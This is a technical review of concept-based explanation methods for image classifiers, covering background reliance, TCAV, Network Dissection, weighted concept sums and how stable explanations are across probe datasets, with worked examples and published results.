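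The dog vector is another weak point. It may partly represent whether an image has anything pasted in, because only its positive examples do. The contrast can also be unstable. When Schrouff and colleagues computed it for networks trained on coloured bars, the 95% confidence interval for TCAV ran from 0 to 1 in five of six cases. With their own path method and a black baseline, no interval was wider than 0.18.

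### Swapping the background

The effect of a background is easier to measure than that of most concepts because the object usually has an outline. A researcher can cut the object out, paste it onto another background and see whether the prediction changes, without computing a concept vector. But pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, which may themselves change the prediction.

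In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and made two versions by pasting the objects onto new backgrounds. In Mixed-Same, each object gets a background from another picture of its own class. In Mixed-Rand, the background comes from a random class. The background gap is the accuracy on Mixed-Same minus the accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Both versions contain the marks of pasting, so the subtraction largely cancels their effect on accuracy.

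ResNet-50, a widely used network, classified 96.2% of the original pictures correctly, 82.3% of Mixed-Same and 76.3% of Mixed-Rand. Accuracy fell 19.9 points from the originals to Mixed-Rand, but the control, Mixed-Same, shows that 13.9 of those points are lost even when the new background suits the object. The background gap is the remaining 6.0 points.

The gap was 6–14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and 13–22 points for networks trained on only the nine classes. For ResNet-50 it rose from 6.0 to 14.3, so a result for an architecture trained on one dataset doesn't carry over to the same architecture trained on another. Xiao and colleagues tested whether finer classes or more data accounted for the difference, and neither did. Researchers still use the two versions to compare new models, for example in *LeVLJEPA* (2026).

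An average gap can hide bad cases. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the network predict the background's class, and one insect background did this for up to 52% of non-insect objects. They also report that networks needed the background for about 35% of pictures. That figure is probably too high, because it counts pictures that a network got right in the original and wrong in Mixed-Rand, including failures caused by pasting. Networks trained on backgrounds alone reached 40–50% accuracy, against 11% for guessing. This shows that backgrounds are associated with classes, but not that an ordinary network uses that association.

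Training on Mixed-Rand raised accuracy on Mixed-Rand by 17.3 points and made the network's predictions almost independent of the background. It also lowered accuracy on the original pictures, which may outweigh the benefit if the classifier will only be used on objects in their usual places.

An analyst can also leave the background where it is and degrade it. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, added random noise to the object in one copy of a picture and to everything else in another. Their dataset, RIVAL10, has about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in 10 classes, with outlines for the object and for each of 18 attributes, such as wings and wheels. If $a_{fg}$ is the accuracy with noisy objects, $a_{bg}$ the accuracy with noisy backgrounds and $\bar a$ their average, the relative foreground sensitivity is

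$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}.$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average, which allows a fair comparison between networks that differ in how well they tolerate noise. A network with 90% accuracy when the background is noisy and 60% when the object is noisy has an average of 75% and a sensitivity of $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$. A negative value means that noise in the background lowers accuracy more than noise in the object.

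Reliance on the background varied greatly by class. For ships and birds, networks were often more sensitive to the background than to the object, and the saliency maps for some of these pictures highlighted water, coasts, twigs and bird feeders. Training on pictures altered to fool the network increased reliance on backgrounds in ResNets, although people had expected a decrease. Saliency maps alone would not have revealed such differences between networks, because their average overlap with the objects was about the same for every network.

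However, adding noise is not the same as removal, and a network's response to a corrupted picture may not carry over to a clean one. *DECAF* (You, 2026) gradually revealed pairs of ImageNet-9 pictures, each pair showing the same object on two backgrounds. Changing only how the pictures were revealed raised the total response to the background by nearly 80%, but barely changed the part of that response that agreed with the difference between the complete pictures. Judging a classifier by complete pictures is safer where possible.

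### Recent classifiers

Classifiers still depend on backgrounds in 2026, and the amount varies so much between objects that one number describes it poorly. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted 8 kinds of object onto 8 kinds of background and tested 40 ImageNet classifiers. Half of them supplied a table of background effects, which gives the change in accuracy compared with the same objects on plain grey. Part of it, in percentage points:

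| | Sky | Grass | Snow | Sea | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.4 | −2.1 |
| Truck | −0.5 | −18.9 | −10.9 | −21.4 | −6.5 |
| Cat | −6.2 | −23.9 | −20.3 | −23.7 | −13.5 |
| Airplane | −5.5 | −44.1 | −30.2 | −36.5 | −51.3 |

The classifier can recognise dogs on almost any background, but it needs something like sky to recognise airplanes. Clutter could explain part of the fall for airplanes on buildings, but recognition also fell by 30 points on snow, which is often nearly as plain as sky. The rarity of airplanes appearing with buildings doesn't fully explain the fall either, since 37% of the airplane pictures in the photo collection that supplied the objects also show a building.

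Li then looked for the hardest pairing, the one that gives each object a different background and makes accuracy as low as possible. It puts airplanes on buildings, trucks on the sea and cats on grass. The other half of the classifiers, tested on new photographs, scored 50.3% on random pairings, 43.7% on the hardest one and 57.7% on the easiest. These pairings differ only in how they combine the same objects and backgrounds. As a control, Li pasted each object back onto its own photograph and left out any classifier whose correct answers, out of 800, changed by more than 8. Six of the 20 classifiers failed this check on the new photographs, which suggests that pasting alone is still a serious problem.

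The weakest classifiers lost the most. Training data also seemed to matter, since the classifiers trained only on the standard ImageNet set lost 7.2 points on the new photographs, while the five trained on additional data lost 4.6. Five is a small group, but those classifiers also lost less on two other sets of photographs.

Image-text models used as classifiers have the same weakness. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) describes a test with pictures of a person doing one activity in the setting of another. Choosing from 400 action descriptions, CLIP named the setting's activity 15.07% of the time and the person's activity 4.32% of the time.

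In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) measured confidence instead of accuracy on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Their measure was the margin between the scores of the two classes. In two CLIP models and SigLIP, swapping land for water moved the margin 1.39 to 1.67 times as much as swapping one background for another of the same type. Swaps within a type therefore moved it 60–72% as much as swaps between types. Without the same-type comparison, an analyst would attribute all the movement to the type of background.

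A classifier's design can make it depend on the background. A diffusion classifier picks the class whose description best helps an image generator reconstruct the picture, and errors in the background count as much as errors in the object. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) reports that removing the background lowered such a classifier's accuracy to 81.30%, while a conventional classifier reached 97.14%, only slightly below its accuracy on unaltered pictures.

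Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, provide some evidence that models' behavior on edited pictures predicts their behavior on ordinary ones. They studied 40 models that answer questions about pictures. To measure reliance on the scene, they erased an object from a scene that suggests it and recorded how often a model said the object was there. They then subtracted the error rate for an unrelated absent object in the same edited picture. Among the 18 models they compared on ordinary photographs, those with higher reliance more often reported objects that weren't there. These models aren't classifiers in the strict sense, but the result makes it less likely that tests with edited pictures measure only a reaction to editing.

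### What a concept method can add

A fall in accuracy doesn't explain individual errors. The CounterAnimals benchmark, for instance, divides animal photographs into an easy set with common backgrounds and a hard set with unusual ones, and uses the difference in accuracy as a sign of dependence on the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) examines individual errors by grouping the patches of a picture by their representation in CLIP, blocking CLIP's access to one group at a time, and recording how far the match with the predicted class falls. If the patches that most affect the match lie mostly outside the animal, the method counts the error as background-driven.

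CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the method attributed a similar share of errors to the background in each set (6.23% and 7.26%, respectively). Across both sets, 60.4% of errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. The hard photographs apparently also differ from the easy ones in pose, size and other respects.

Backgrounds may still matter to CLIP despite the low share. When Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to put objects of 33 classes into 20 kinds of background, CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.78 points on average, by more than 50 for some classes and hardly at all for others. They did not control for other changes made by the editing model. The two results are compatible. CLIP may label the jaguar "cheetah" based on the animal's appearance, without a forest background to support the correct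 label. The method would count this as an error about the object, although a different background might have prevented it.

### Background inside the concept vector

Concept vectors can themselves encode the background, so that a vector for "fox" partly represents fields. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues tested for this in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025), using 20 concepts from one dataset and 50 from another, in seven networks. They used vectors that mark where a concept occurs in a picture, and measured how well the marked area overlaps with the object's true area. The overlap is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. They then pasted the objects onto ten kinds of scene and compared the overlap in each with the average over arbitrary backgrounds.

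For boats, the overlap was 14.0% higher than average at the water and 37.9% lower in engine rooms. Indoors, it was 8.4% higher than average for cats and 19.9% lower for airplanes. Some of these differences can be explained without a learned association between object and background. Engine rooms lowered the overlap for nearly every concept, which looks more like an effect of clutter. The overlap for potted plants was 16.5% lower in gardens, perhaps because the vector marked the plants that were already there. Schwalbe and colleagues removed backgrounds that seemed to contain the concept, but they acknowledge that this filter makes mistakes.

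They warn that vectors for animals may fail on roads, which would matter for automated driving. Their numbers support this only weakly. Roads lowered the overlap for red foxes by 0.9% with one way of computing the vectors and 2.4% with another, and wild boars did slightly better on roads than on an average background. Boats and street signs, which lost about 10% with the first kind of vector, are stronger evidence that the bias is real.

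Their remedy is to paste the example objects onto random backgrounds before fitting the vector. They tried photographs of scenes, patchworks of several photographs, and backgrounds from an image generator. These vectors pointed in clearly different directions from the ordinary ones. They detected objects better on changed backgrounds, and as well or nearly as well on the original pictures. One random background per example and a single late layer were enough, so the method takes little extra work for anyone who already has outlines of the objects.

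If a vector still does worse on some backgrounds after this treatment, the cause may be the network itself, because the example pictures no longer link the object to a scene. Schwalbe and colleagues left open whether the network's predictions then fail on the same backgrounds, and they didn't test TCAV. Its vectors usually cover the whole picture, so they are probably more prone to the problem, because most of a typical picture is background.

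Object and background may be easier to separate in image-text models. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, report that these models represent a scene roughly as the sum of an object part and a background part. They used this to build representations that ignore the background, then trained a classifier on them using only birds shown against the usual background for their type. The classifier was still more than 90% accurate on the combination of bird and background in Waterbirds where it did worst.

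### When a swap is enough

If an outline of the object is available, swapping the background is enough to test whether the background matters and how much. The results should be compared with those for pictures edited the same way, such as ones with another background of the same type or with the object pasted back into its own photograph. An analyst who suspects particular scenes can swap those in and make a table like Li's, with about 100 pictures for each combination. TCAV would add little, because its score for "snow" doesn't measure how large the effect is, and its vector may also reflect things that tend to appear in snow.

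A concept method is more useful after a background swap has shown an unexplained effect. It can suggest that ship predictions depend on the coastline rather than the sky, or separate errors that involve the background from confusions between similar animals. The analyst can then test the suggestion with another edit. A concept method is also an option when no clean swap is possible. For example, if a classifier tells bedrooms from kitchens, there is no object to cut out of the images, because the bed, walls and window are all part of the scene it is supposed to recognise.

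## Which objects explain a scene class

An engineer may want to know which objects make up a scene class, such as "bathroom" or "golf course", for the model. The usual answer is a list of objects, such as a toilet, a shower and a bathtub, drawn from the concepts that people have labelled in a probe dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues examined how far one can trust such lists, using a ResNet18, a fairly small convolutional network, trained on Places365, a collection of photographs sorted into 365 types of scene. Besides TCAV, they applied a weighted sum of objects, which explains a class, and Network Dissection, which explains single units inside the network.

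### Adding up objects

To build the weighted sum, an analyst needs only the classifier's predictions and the labels of the probe dataset. For each photograph $x_i$, they record the class $\hat y_i$ that the classifier predicts and a list $A(x_i)$ with a 1 for every concept in the photograph and a 0 for every concept that is absent. They then look for the weights $W$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \text{CrossEntropy}\big(\hat y_i,\, W^{T}A(x_i)\big) + \lambda \lVert W\rVert_1 .$$

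The first term is large when the weighted sum gives a low probability to the class the classifier chose. The second term penalizes the total size of the weights, which drives most of them to exactly zero, and a larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter list. The target is the classifier's prediction, even when it is wrong, because the aim is to imitate the classifier.

Ramaswamy and colleagues give an example with six concepts:

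$$\text{golf course} = 2.61\,\text{grass} - 1.94\,\text{building} + 1.85\,\text{sky} - 1.75\,\text{wall} + 1.03\,\text{person} - 0.87\,\text{road} + 3.71$$

The constant at the end balances the scores of different classes. A photograph with grass and sky and none of the other four scores $2.61 + 1.85 + 3.71 = 8.17$. Another photograph has a building, sky, a person and a road, but no grass or wall. Its scores are

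$$\begin{aligned}
\text{golf course} &= -1.94 + 1.85 + 1.03 - 0.87 + 3.71 = 3.78,\\
\text{street} &= 2.11 + 2.06 + 1.50 - 0.88 + 1.04 = 5.83.
\end{aligned}$$

"Street" has the higher score, so the explanation implies that the classifier will probably choose "street".

The weights describe associations. A person adds 1.03 to "golf course", perhaps because golfers appear in many of the photographs the classifier assigns to that class, but the calculation doesn't show that the network responds to people. Fitting all the weights together adjusts each concept for the others on the list, but not for anything nobody labelled. When two concepts nearly always appear together, such as a bed and a pillow, the penalty also tends to keep one and drop the other, and a few different photographs can change which one stays.

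### Labels for single units

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared the region where a unit is active with the regions that people have outlined. For each unit $k$ of a convolutional layer, the method works as follows:

- It runs all the probe photographs through the network and finds the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
- It enlarges the unit's grid of activations to the size of the photograph and marks the pixels above the threshold. This gives a mask $M_k(x)$.
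- It compares the mask with the outlined region $L_c(x)$ of each concept $c$, over the whole dataset:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}.$$

- It labels the unit with the concept that has the highest overlap, provided the overlap is above 0.04.

The mask always covers 0.5% of the pixels, whatever the size of the concept, so even a cut-off of 0.04 rules out very common and very rare concepts. If walls covered 20% of all pixels, a unit that responded only to walls could score at most $0.005/0.2 = 0.025$ and would get no label. With a very rare concept, most of the mask has to lie outside the concept, which also keeps the score low. Only concepts that cover between about 0.02% and 12.5% of the pixels can reach the cut-off. These limits are approximate because the sums leave out photographs with no labels of the concept's kind. This may be why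 none of the labels that Ramaswamy and colleagues list for their network is "wall", "sky" or "floor".

Bau and colleagues showed people 15 photographs per unit and asked whether the unit's label fitted the highlighted patches. In the last convolutional layer of an older scene network, the raters accepted 71% of these labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer they accepted 37%, compared with 82%. These figures cover only units that people had been able to interpret. When the researchers mixed the units' outputs with a random rotation, which loses no information, the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Single units therefore seem more likely to match concepts than arbitrary directions are.

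A unit's label is the best match on the list of concepts, but that match can still be poor. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, tested the units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in three networks, two of them trained on Places365. Pictures of buses activated these units more than other pictures did on average, but as bus detectors the units missed many buses or raised many false alarms. This test is stricter than the original one because it scores whole pictures rather than regions. Still, the results rule out reading the label "bus" as "responds only to buses".

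A unit's label also doesn't show which classes depend on the unit. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* by switching units off. They ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a Places365 network by how much each mattered for "ski resort", and the top four had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree. Without these four, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Without the top 20, it fell to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

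That last comparison helps resolve an earlier dispute. Some researchers had found that units selective for one class contributed little to a network's accuracy, and concluded that studying single units might be misleading. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) points out that a network with 365 classes can fail badly on one of them with almost no change in its average accuracy.

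### One classifier, two probe datasets

Ramaswamy and colleagues explained their classifier once with ADE20k (19,733 photographs) and once with Pascal (10,103). The classifier stayed the same, so the explanations ought to have been similar. For the weighted sum, the concepts with the largest weights included these:

| Class | With ADE20k | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
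| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

An engineer who had only the Pascal list might start looking for dogs in the training photographs of corn fields.

A shortage of data probably explains much of this. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted the weights on 60% of each dataset, which for Pascal is about 6,060 photographs, or 17 per scene class on average. If several of the photographs the classifier calls "corn field" happen to show a dog, "dog" gets a large weight. Pascal's bedroom photographs also tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room, whereas ADE20k has pictures of whole bedrooms.

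Network Dissection labelled 123 units with both datasets, and 60 got very different labels (the paper's appendix puts this at 69). Unit 239 was "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal, and unit 257 was "tent" with one and "bus" with the other. Only 7 of the 69 units passed the 0.04 cut-off for both concepts in the same dataset, so Ramaswamy and colleagues reject the explanation that both labels might be right, even though a single unit can respond to several unrelated things.

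That check is weak because its result depends on how many pool tables Pascal contains. In Pascal, unit 239 has an overlap of 0.171 with horses and 0.000 with pool tables. If Pascal has few or no pool tables, the overlap with pool tables would be close to zero even for a unit that responds to every one. Testing the unit on equal numbers of pool tables and horses would settle which it responds to more.

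The concept vectors from the two datasets were nearly unrelated too, with a mean similarity of 0.078 in the paper's text and 0.087 in its table. But they ranked a photograph with the concept above one without it 92% of the time on average for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal. In a layer with hundreds of units, many directions can separate the same two sets of photographs, so a low similarity doesn't prove that either vector fails to represent its concept. The low similarity still matters for TCAV, because the slope of the class score depends on the vector's direction.

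The list also depends on which of the classifier's outputs the weighted sum has to imitate. *UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) varied this while using the same ResNet18, trained on Places365, and the same ADE20k photographs. When the sum had to match the scores of all the classes, the top three concepts for "bedroom" were a bed, a building (with a negative weight) and a pillow. When it had to match only the predicted class, they were a cap, a buffet and a saucepan. Across six versions of the method, two explanations of the same scene typically shared just 1 of their 10 most important concepts. Some of this disagreement is artificial, because the researchers removed correlated concepts separately for some of the versions, which left those versions with different candidate concepts. The two "bedroom" explanations had the same candidates.

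### Are toilets harder to learn than bathrooms?

A list like "toilet, shower, bathtub" suggests that the network first detects those objects and then infers that the scene is a bathroom. If so, the objects should be easier to learn than the class. To test this, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a linear predictor for each concept and measured its average precision, which is high when photographs with the concept rank above those without it. They adjusted the scores to what they would be if every concept and class occurred in 1 of 365 photographs. A random ranking would then score about 0.3% and a perfect one 100%.

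The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. They also looked at the five most important concepts for ten classes according to interpretable basis decomposition (IBD), a method that splits a class's weights in the last layer into a sum of concept vectors and a remainder. Every class had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class itself, and for "bathroom" and "kitchen" all five were:

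| Class | Most important concepts |
|---|---|
| Bathroom, 43.3% | toilet 39.9, shower 18.8, countertop 12.6, bathtub 11.1, screen door 9.6 |
| Kitchen, 33.9% | work surface 24.8, stove 18.2, cabinet 10.3, refrigerator 8.8, doorframe 2.8 |
| Art gallery, 27.4% | binder 42.6, drawing 10.8, painting 10.5, frame 2.5, sculpture 0.7 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn, which seems too strong. They add that easily learned concepts are not enough to make an explanation correct.

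The comparison is uneven. The network learned "bathroom" by adjusting all its layers on 1.6 million photographs, over 4,000 per class. The concept predictors were linear models trained on fixed features, and for some concepts they had little more than ten positive examples. A low score may therefore show only that the predictor had too few examples. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note that such a predictor can also fail because the network represents the concept non-linearly.

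Even with equal data, a scene class can be easier to recognize than any of the objects it depends on, because weak evidence adds up. Suppose a network has detectors for five bathroom objects, each active in 70% of bathrooms and 30% of other rooms, independently of the others. Each detector alone can tell whether a room is a bathroom with 70% accuracy. If the network takes a majority vote of all five, its accuracy rises to 84%, even though it is using poor detectors, such as the one for bathtubs.

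In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) took photographs in which people had outlined the objects. They removed the objects one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowered the correct class's score least, until the network misclassified the scene. What remained just before that point was roughly the minimum the network needed to classify the scene correctly. For art galleries, it included paintings in 81% of cases, although "painting" is much harder to learn than "art gallery" in the table above. For bedrooms, it included the bed in 87% of cases and the wall in only 28%. The network was an earlier one with 205 scene classes, and removing objects in a different order could leave different ones behind. Still, it seems unlikely that paintings would remain so often if the network made no use of them.

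Low learnability is therefore a reason to test a concept by removing it. It is enough to rule the concept out only when the score is close to that of a random ranking, because the network's features may then hold no information about the concept. Screen doors score 9.6%, far above that level. High learnability doesn't prove that the model uses a concept, since *ICON decomposition* (2026) warns that a concept can be readable from a layer without the model relying on it.

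### How many objects a reader can use

An explanation can match the classifier closely and still be useless to people if it has too many terms. In the study with 125 participants, people saw a photograph and a set of concepts, ticked the concepts they could see in the photograph, and watched a program add up the scores for four scenes. They then guessed which scene the classifier had chosen. A comparison group saw ten example photographs per scene instead of concepts.

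| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts recognised (%) | 71.7 | 61.0 | 56.8 | – |
| Predictions guessed correctly (%) | 64.8 | 63.2 | 63.6 | 60.0 |
| Median time per photograph (s) | 17.4 | 27.5 | 46.2 | 11.6 |

The researchers used only photographs for which the weighted sum agreed with the classifier, so anyone who ticked every concept correctly would have seen the right scene score highest each time. The errors came from people failing to see or recognise the objects. In ordinary use, the explanation's own errors would add to these.

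The advantage of 4.8 percentage points over example photographs is well within chance. Each of those two groups had 25 people, with standard deviations of 23.9 and 30.2 points, so the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{23.9^2}{25} + \frac{30.2^2}{25}} \approx 7.7 .$$

The true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from 11 points in favour of the examples to 20 points in favour of the concepts.

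Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend fewer than 32 concepts. They base this on how well participants recognized the concepts, how long they took and how many concepts they preferred, because participants' guesses were practically as accurate with 8 concepts as with 32. When participants could choose among 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and an engineer looking for a fault might accept a longer list. But the study gives no reason to show more than 8 concepts to someone who has to check every object by eye.

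### What the list leaves out

A short list of labelled objects may cover only part of what the classifier does. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ELUDE*, measured how much. They first fitted the weighted sum described above. They then froze its weights $W_A$ and added a second sum over the network's own features $f(x)$, to capture what the labels had missed. The scores for a photograph $x$ become

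$$s(x) = W_A^{T}A(x) + V^{T}U f(x),$$

with $U$ and $V$ chosen so that the scores match the classifier's predictions as closely as possible.

The order matters because the features alone could reproduce every prediction, leaving nothing for the labels to explain. The matrix $U$ has a low rank $r$, so the remainder is limited to $r$ directions of the feature space, few enough for a person to inspect.

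They tried this on versions of the scene classifier with different numbers of classes, using 112 labelled objects and parts from ADE20k. For a version that only distinguished indoor from outdoor scenes, six concepts (sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling) reproduced 95.7% of its predictions. For a version with 16 types of scene, 29 concepts reproduced 46.2%. Those 29 concepts reproduced 99.0% of the "home or hotel" predictions but none for seven other types, including "indoor transport" and "mountains, desert and sky". Adding a remainder of rank 4 raised the overall share reproduced to above 70%, and rank 8 raised it to above 75%.

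The researchers looked at the photographs that most activated the remaining directions and recognised candidates for new concepts, such as castle-like buildings and bowling alleys. An analyst could label these and fit the sum again. However, the method attributes to the labels everything they can predict, including predictions that really rest on something else in the same photographs. The 46.2% is therefore the share that the labels can reproduce, and the share that depends on the labelled objects may be smaller. Ramaswamy and colleagues warn against calling a model interpretable just because its remainder has only a few dimensions.

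*Overlooked Factors* compares these figures with a ceiling of 97.7% for two classes and 78.0% for sixteen. The ceiling is how well a new last layer trained on ADE20k could imitate the classifier. With all 365 classes, it was 75.7% for ADE20k and 63.7% for Pascal. The paper calls this a strict upper bound on how much of the model a probe dataset can explain, but that isn't quite right, because the classifier's original last layer is also a linear function of the same features and reproduces the predictions perfectly. The ceiling measures how much one can learn about the classifier from a limited set of somewhat different photographs. This makes it a useful warning that anyone can compute before trusting a list.

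### Better probe data

Besides shorter lists, Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe data that resembles the training data and concepts that are easier to learn than the classes. They admit both are hard to get because few datasets have concept labels.

Another model can supply the missing labels. Bau and colleagues (2020) had a segmentation model outline 1,825 concepts in photographs held back from Places365. This removes the mismatch with the training data but introduces the segmentation model's mistakes. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) uses CLIP-Dissect, which needs no outlines. An analyst supplies any set of pictures and a list of words, CLIP scores every word against every picture, and the method labels each unit with the word whose scores best match the pictures that activate it most. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to propose labels over several rounds, for both convolutional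 networks and vision transformers. Methods like these let analysts explain a scene classifier without relying on Pascal for labels, though the labels still depend on what the labelling model can recognise.

Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, tried to make the explanation itself less sensitive to the dataset. Their method, U-ACE, uses CLIP to score each photograph for each concept, then checks how well the classifier's own features can reproduce those scores. A poor match means a large error $\epsilon_k$ for concept $k$. Before fitting the weights, the method assumes that each one comes from a normal distribution around zero,

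$$w_k \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0,\ \lambda/\epsilon_k^2\big),$$

so a concept with a large error needs strong evidence to get a weight far from zero. A standard fit can do the opposite. Piratla and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting, adding irrelevant concepts with noisy scores makes it ever less likely that the one relevant concept comes out on top.

U-ACE and two older methods were tested on a ResNet18 trained on Places365, with ADE20k and Pascal as probe datasets. Each method ranked the concepts for each of 50 scenes, and the ranks were scaled from 0 to 1. When the probe dataset changed, an important concept moved by an average of 0.41 for the weighted sum with human labels, 0.41 for TCAV and 0.19 for U-ACE. A concept at the top of one list and at a random place on the other would move by 0.5 on average, so the older methods did only a little better than chance.

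It is less clear that the more stable lists are also more correct. Piratla and colleagues judged quality by closeness to the weighted sum with human labels. They consider this weighted sum nearest to the truth, but it was among the least stable. Pulling uncertain weights towards zero would also make two lists agree more, whether or not the classifier uses the concepts.

Analysts can check stability on their own data without a second dataset. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) splits the photographs at random into two groups and lists the most frequent explanations for each. It then divides the number of explanations on both lists by the number on either. Longer explanations agree less, because a difference in a single concept counts as a complete mismatch. This test is easier to pass than exchanging ADE20k for Pascal, since both groups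 come from the same source, so a list that fails it is not worth interpreting.

Concept detectors sometimes work on a dataset they weren't trained on. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* trained linear detectors on simulated street scenes and applied them to photographs of real traffic, where those for the presence and number of pedestrians still worked. The simulated scenes differed only in the concept being detected, so the detectors had little else to learn from. In Pascal, by contrast, dogs appear with sofas, lawns or owners, which a dog detector could also learn from.

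For a scene classifier, a list of concepts from good probe data is best treated as a set of candidate explanations. ADE20k already outlines the objects in its photographs, so an engineer can take the top few concepts for "bathroom", remove each from the photographs that contain it, and count how many the classifier still labels "bathroom". Removing something else of the same size from the same photographs shows how many predictions change because of the editing alone.

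## Which face attributes matter most

Someone who audits a face classifier may want to rank attributes by importance, for example to learn whether smiling matters more than eyeglasses. Researchers mostly study this on CelebA, a set of over 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "bald", "smiling" and "attractive" (the last is the annotators' opinion). Tokas and colleagues trained three networks to predict "attractive" and "male" from these photographs and ranked 26 other attributes by how much they affect each prediction.

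"Matters most" can mean at least two things: having the largest effect on faces that show the attribute, or having the largest average effect over the whole dataset. Suppose hiding eyeglasses lowers the probability of "male" by 0.30 on faces that have them, and hiding a smile lowers it by 0.10 on faces that smile. Eyeglasses matter more in the first sense. But if 5% of faces have eyeglasses and 50% smile, smiling matters more in the second, with an average effect of 0.05 per face compared with 0.015 for eyeglasses. Tokas and colleagues average only over pictures that show the attribute, so their ranking is closer to the first sense.

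### Hiding one attribute at a time

Their method, Hide and Seek, finds the pictures that best match a phrase, hides the matching patches and records how far the predicted probability falls. It needs neither labelled pictures nor access to the inside of the classifier. Because SigLIP places text and pictures in separate parts of their shared space, the method subtracts the average vector of many unrelated words from the phrase's vector before it looks for matches. If $M(x_i)$ is the classifier's probability for picture $x_i$, and $\tilde{x}_i$ is the same picture with the patches hidden, the average fall for attribute $c$ over $K = 50$ pictures is

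$$A_c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[M(x_i) - M(\tilde{x}_i)\big].$$

The method then divides this average by the standard deviation $s_c$ of the 50 falls, so the final score is $A_c / s_c$.

Dividing the average fall in probability by its standard deviation is meant to penalise attributes that SigLIP locates badly, since their falls vary a lot from picture to picture. But the falls can also vary because the classifier relies on the attribute only for some faces. If hiding eyeglasses lowers the probability by 0.30 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.30, eyeglasses score 1. A smile with an average fall of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05 scores 2 and ranks higher, although its average effect is a third as large.

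Tokas and colleagues made the reference ranking by blacking out each attribute along existing outlines, and didn't divide the average falls by their spread. They made a similar reference for COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes, with 20 classes and 103 concepts. COCO-Stuff had no outlines for these concepts, so they used a detection model and a segmentation model to draw them.

They compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_c$ is the difference between the places of attribute $c$ in two rankings of $n$ attributes, then without ties

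$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_c d_c^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the range over the three networks, and for concept bottleneck models also over three versions of the method:

| | Faces | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.42 to 0.62 | 0.26 to 0.34 |
| TCAV | 0.19 to 0.32 | 0.03 to 0.12 |
| Post-hoc concept bottleneck models | 0.14 to 0.29 | 0.02 to 0.21 |

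If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.62 means that a method orders about 72% of attribute pairs the same way as the reference, compared with 50% for guessing. TCAV's best result on faces corresponds to about 61%, and Hide and Seek's results on COCO-Stuff correspond to about 59–62%.

The averages don't show how much the results differed between classes. For one of the networks, a ResNet18, TCAV's correlation was 0.48 for "attractive" and 0.16 for "male", while Hide and Seek's was 0.70 and 0.53. With 26 attributes, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation beyond ±0.39 about 5% of the time. TCAV's ranking for "attractive" therefore seems to be better than chance, but its ranking for "male" could be due to chance.

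Hide and Seek had an advantage in this comparison because Tokas and colleagues chose its settings by how well the results agreed with the same reference. The number of pictures hardly mattered (15 gave 0.60 and 100 gave 0.59), but the image-text model did. Replacing SigLIP with CLIP and keeping the same settings lowered the correlation on faces from 0.62 to 0.24, below TCAV's. With the best settings for CLIP, it was 0.41. An analyst working on a new kind of image has no reference for choosing the model or settings.

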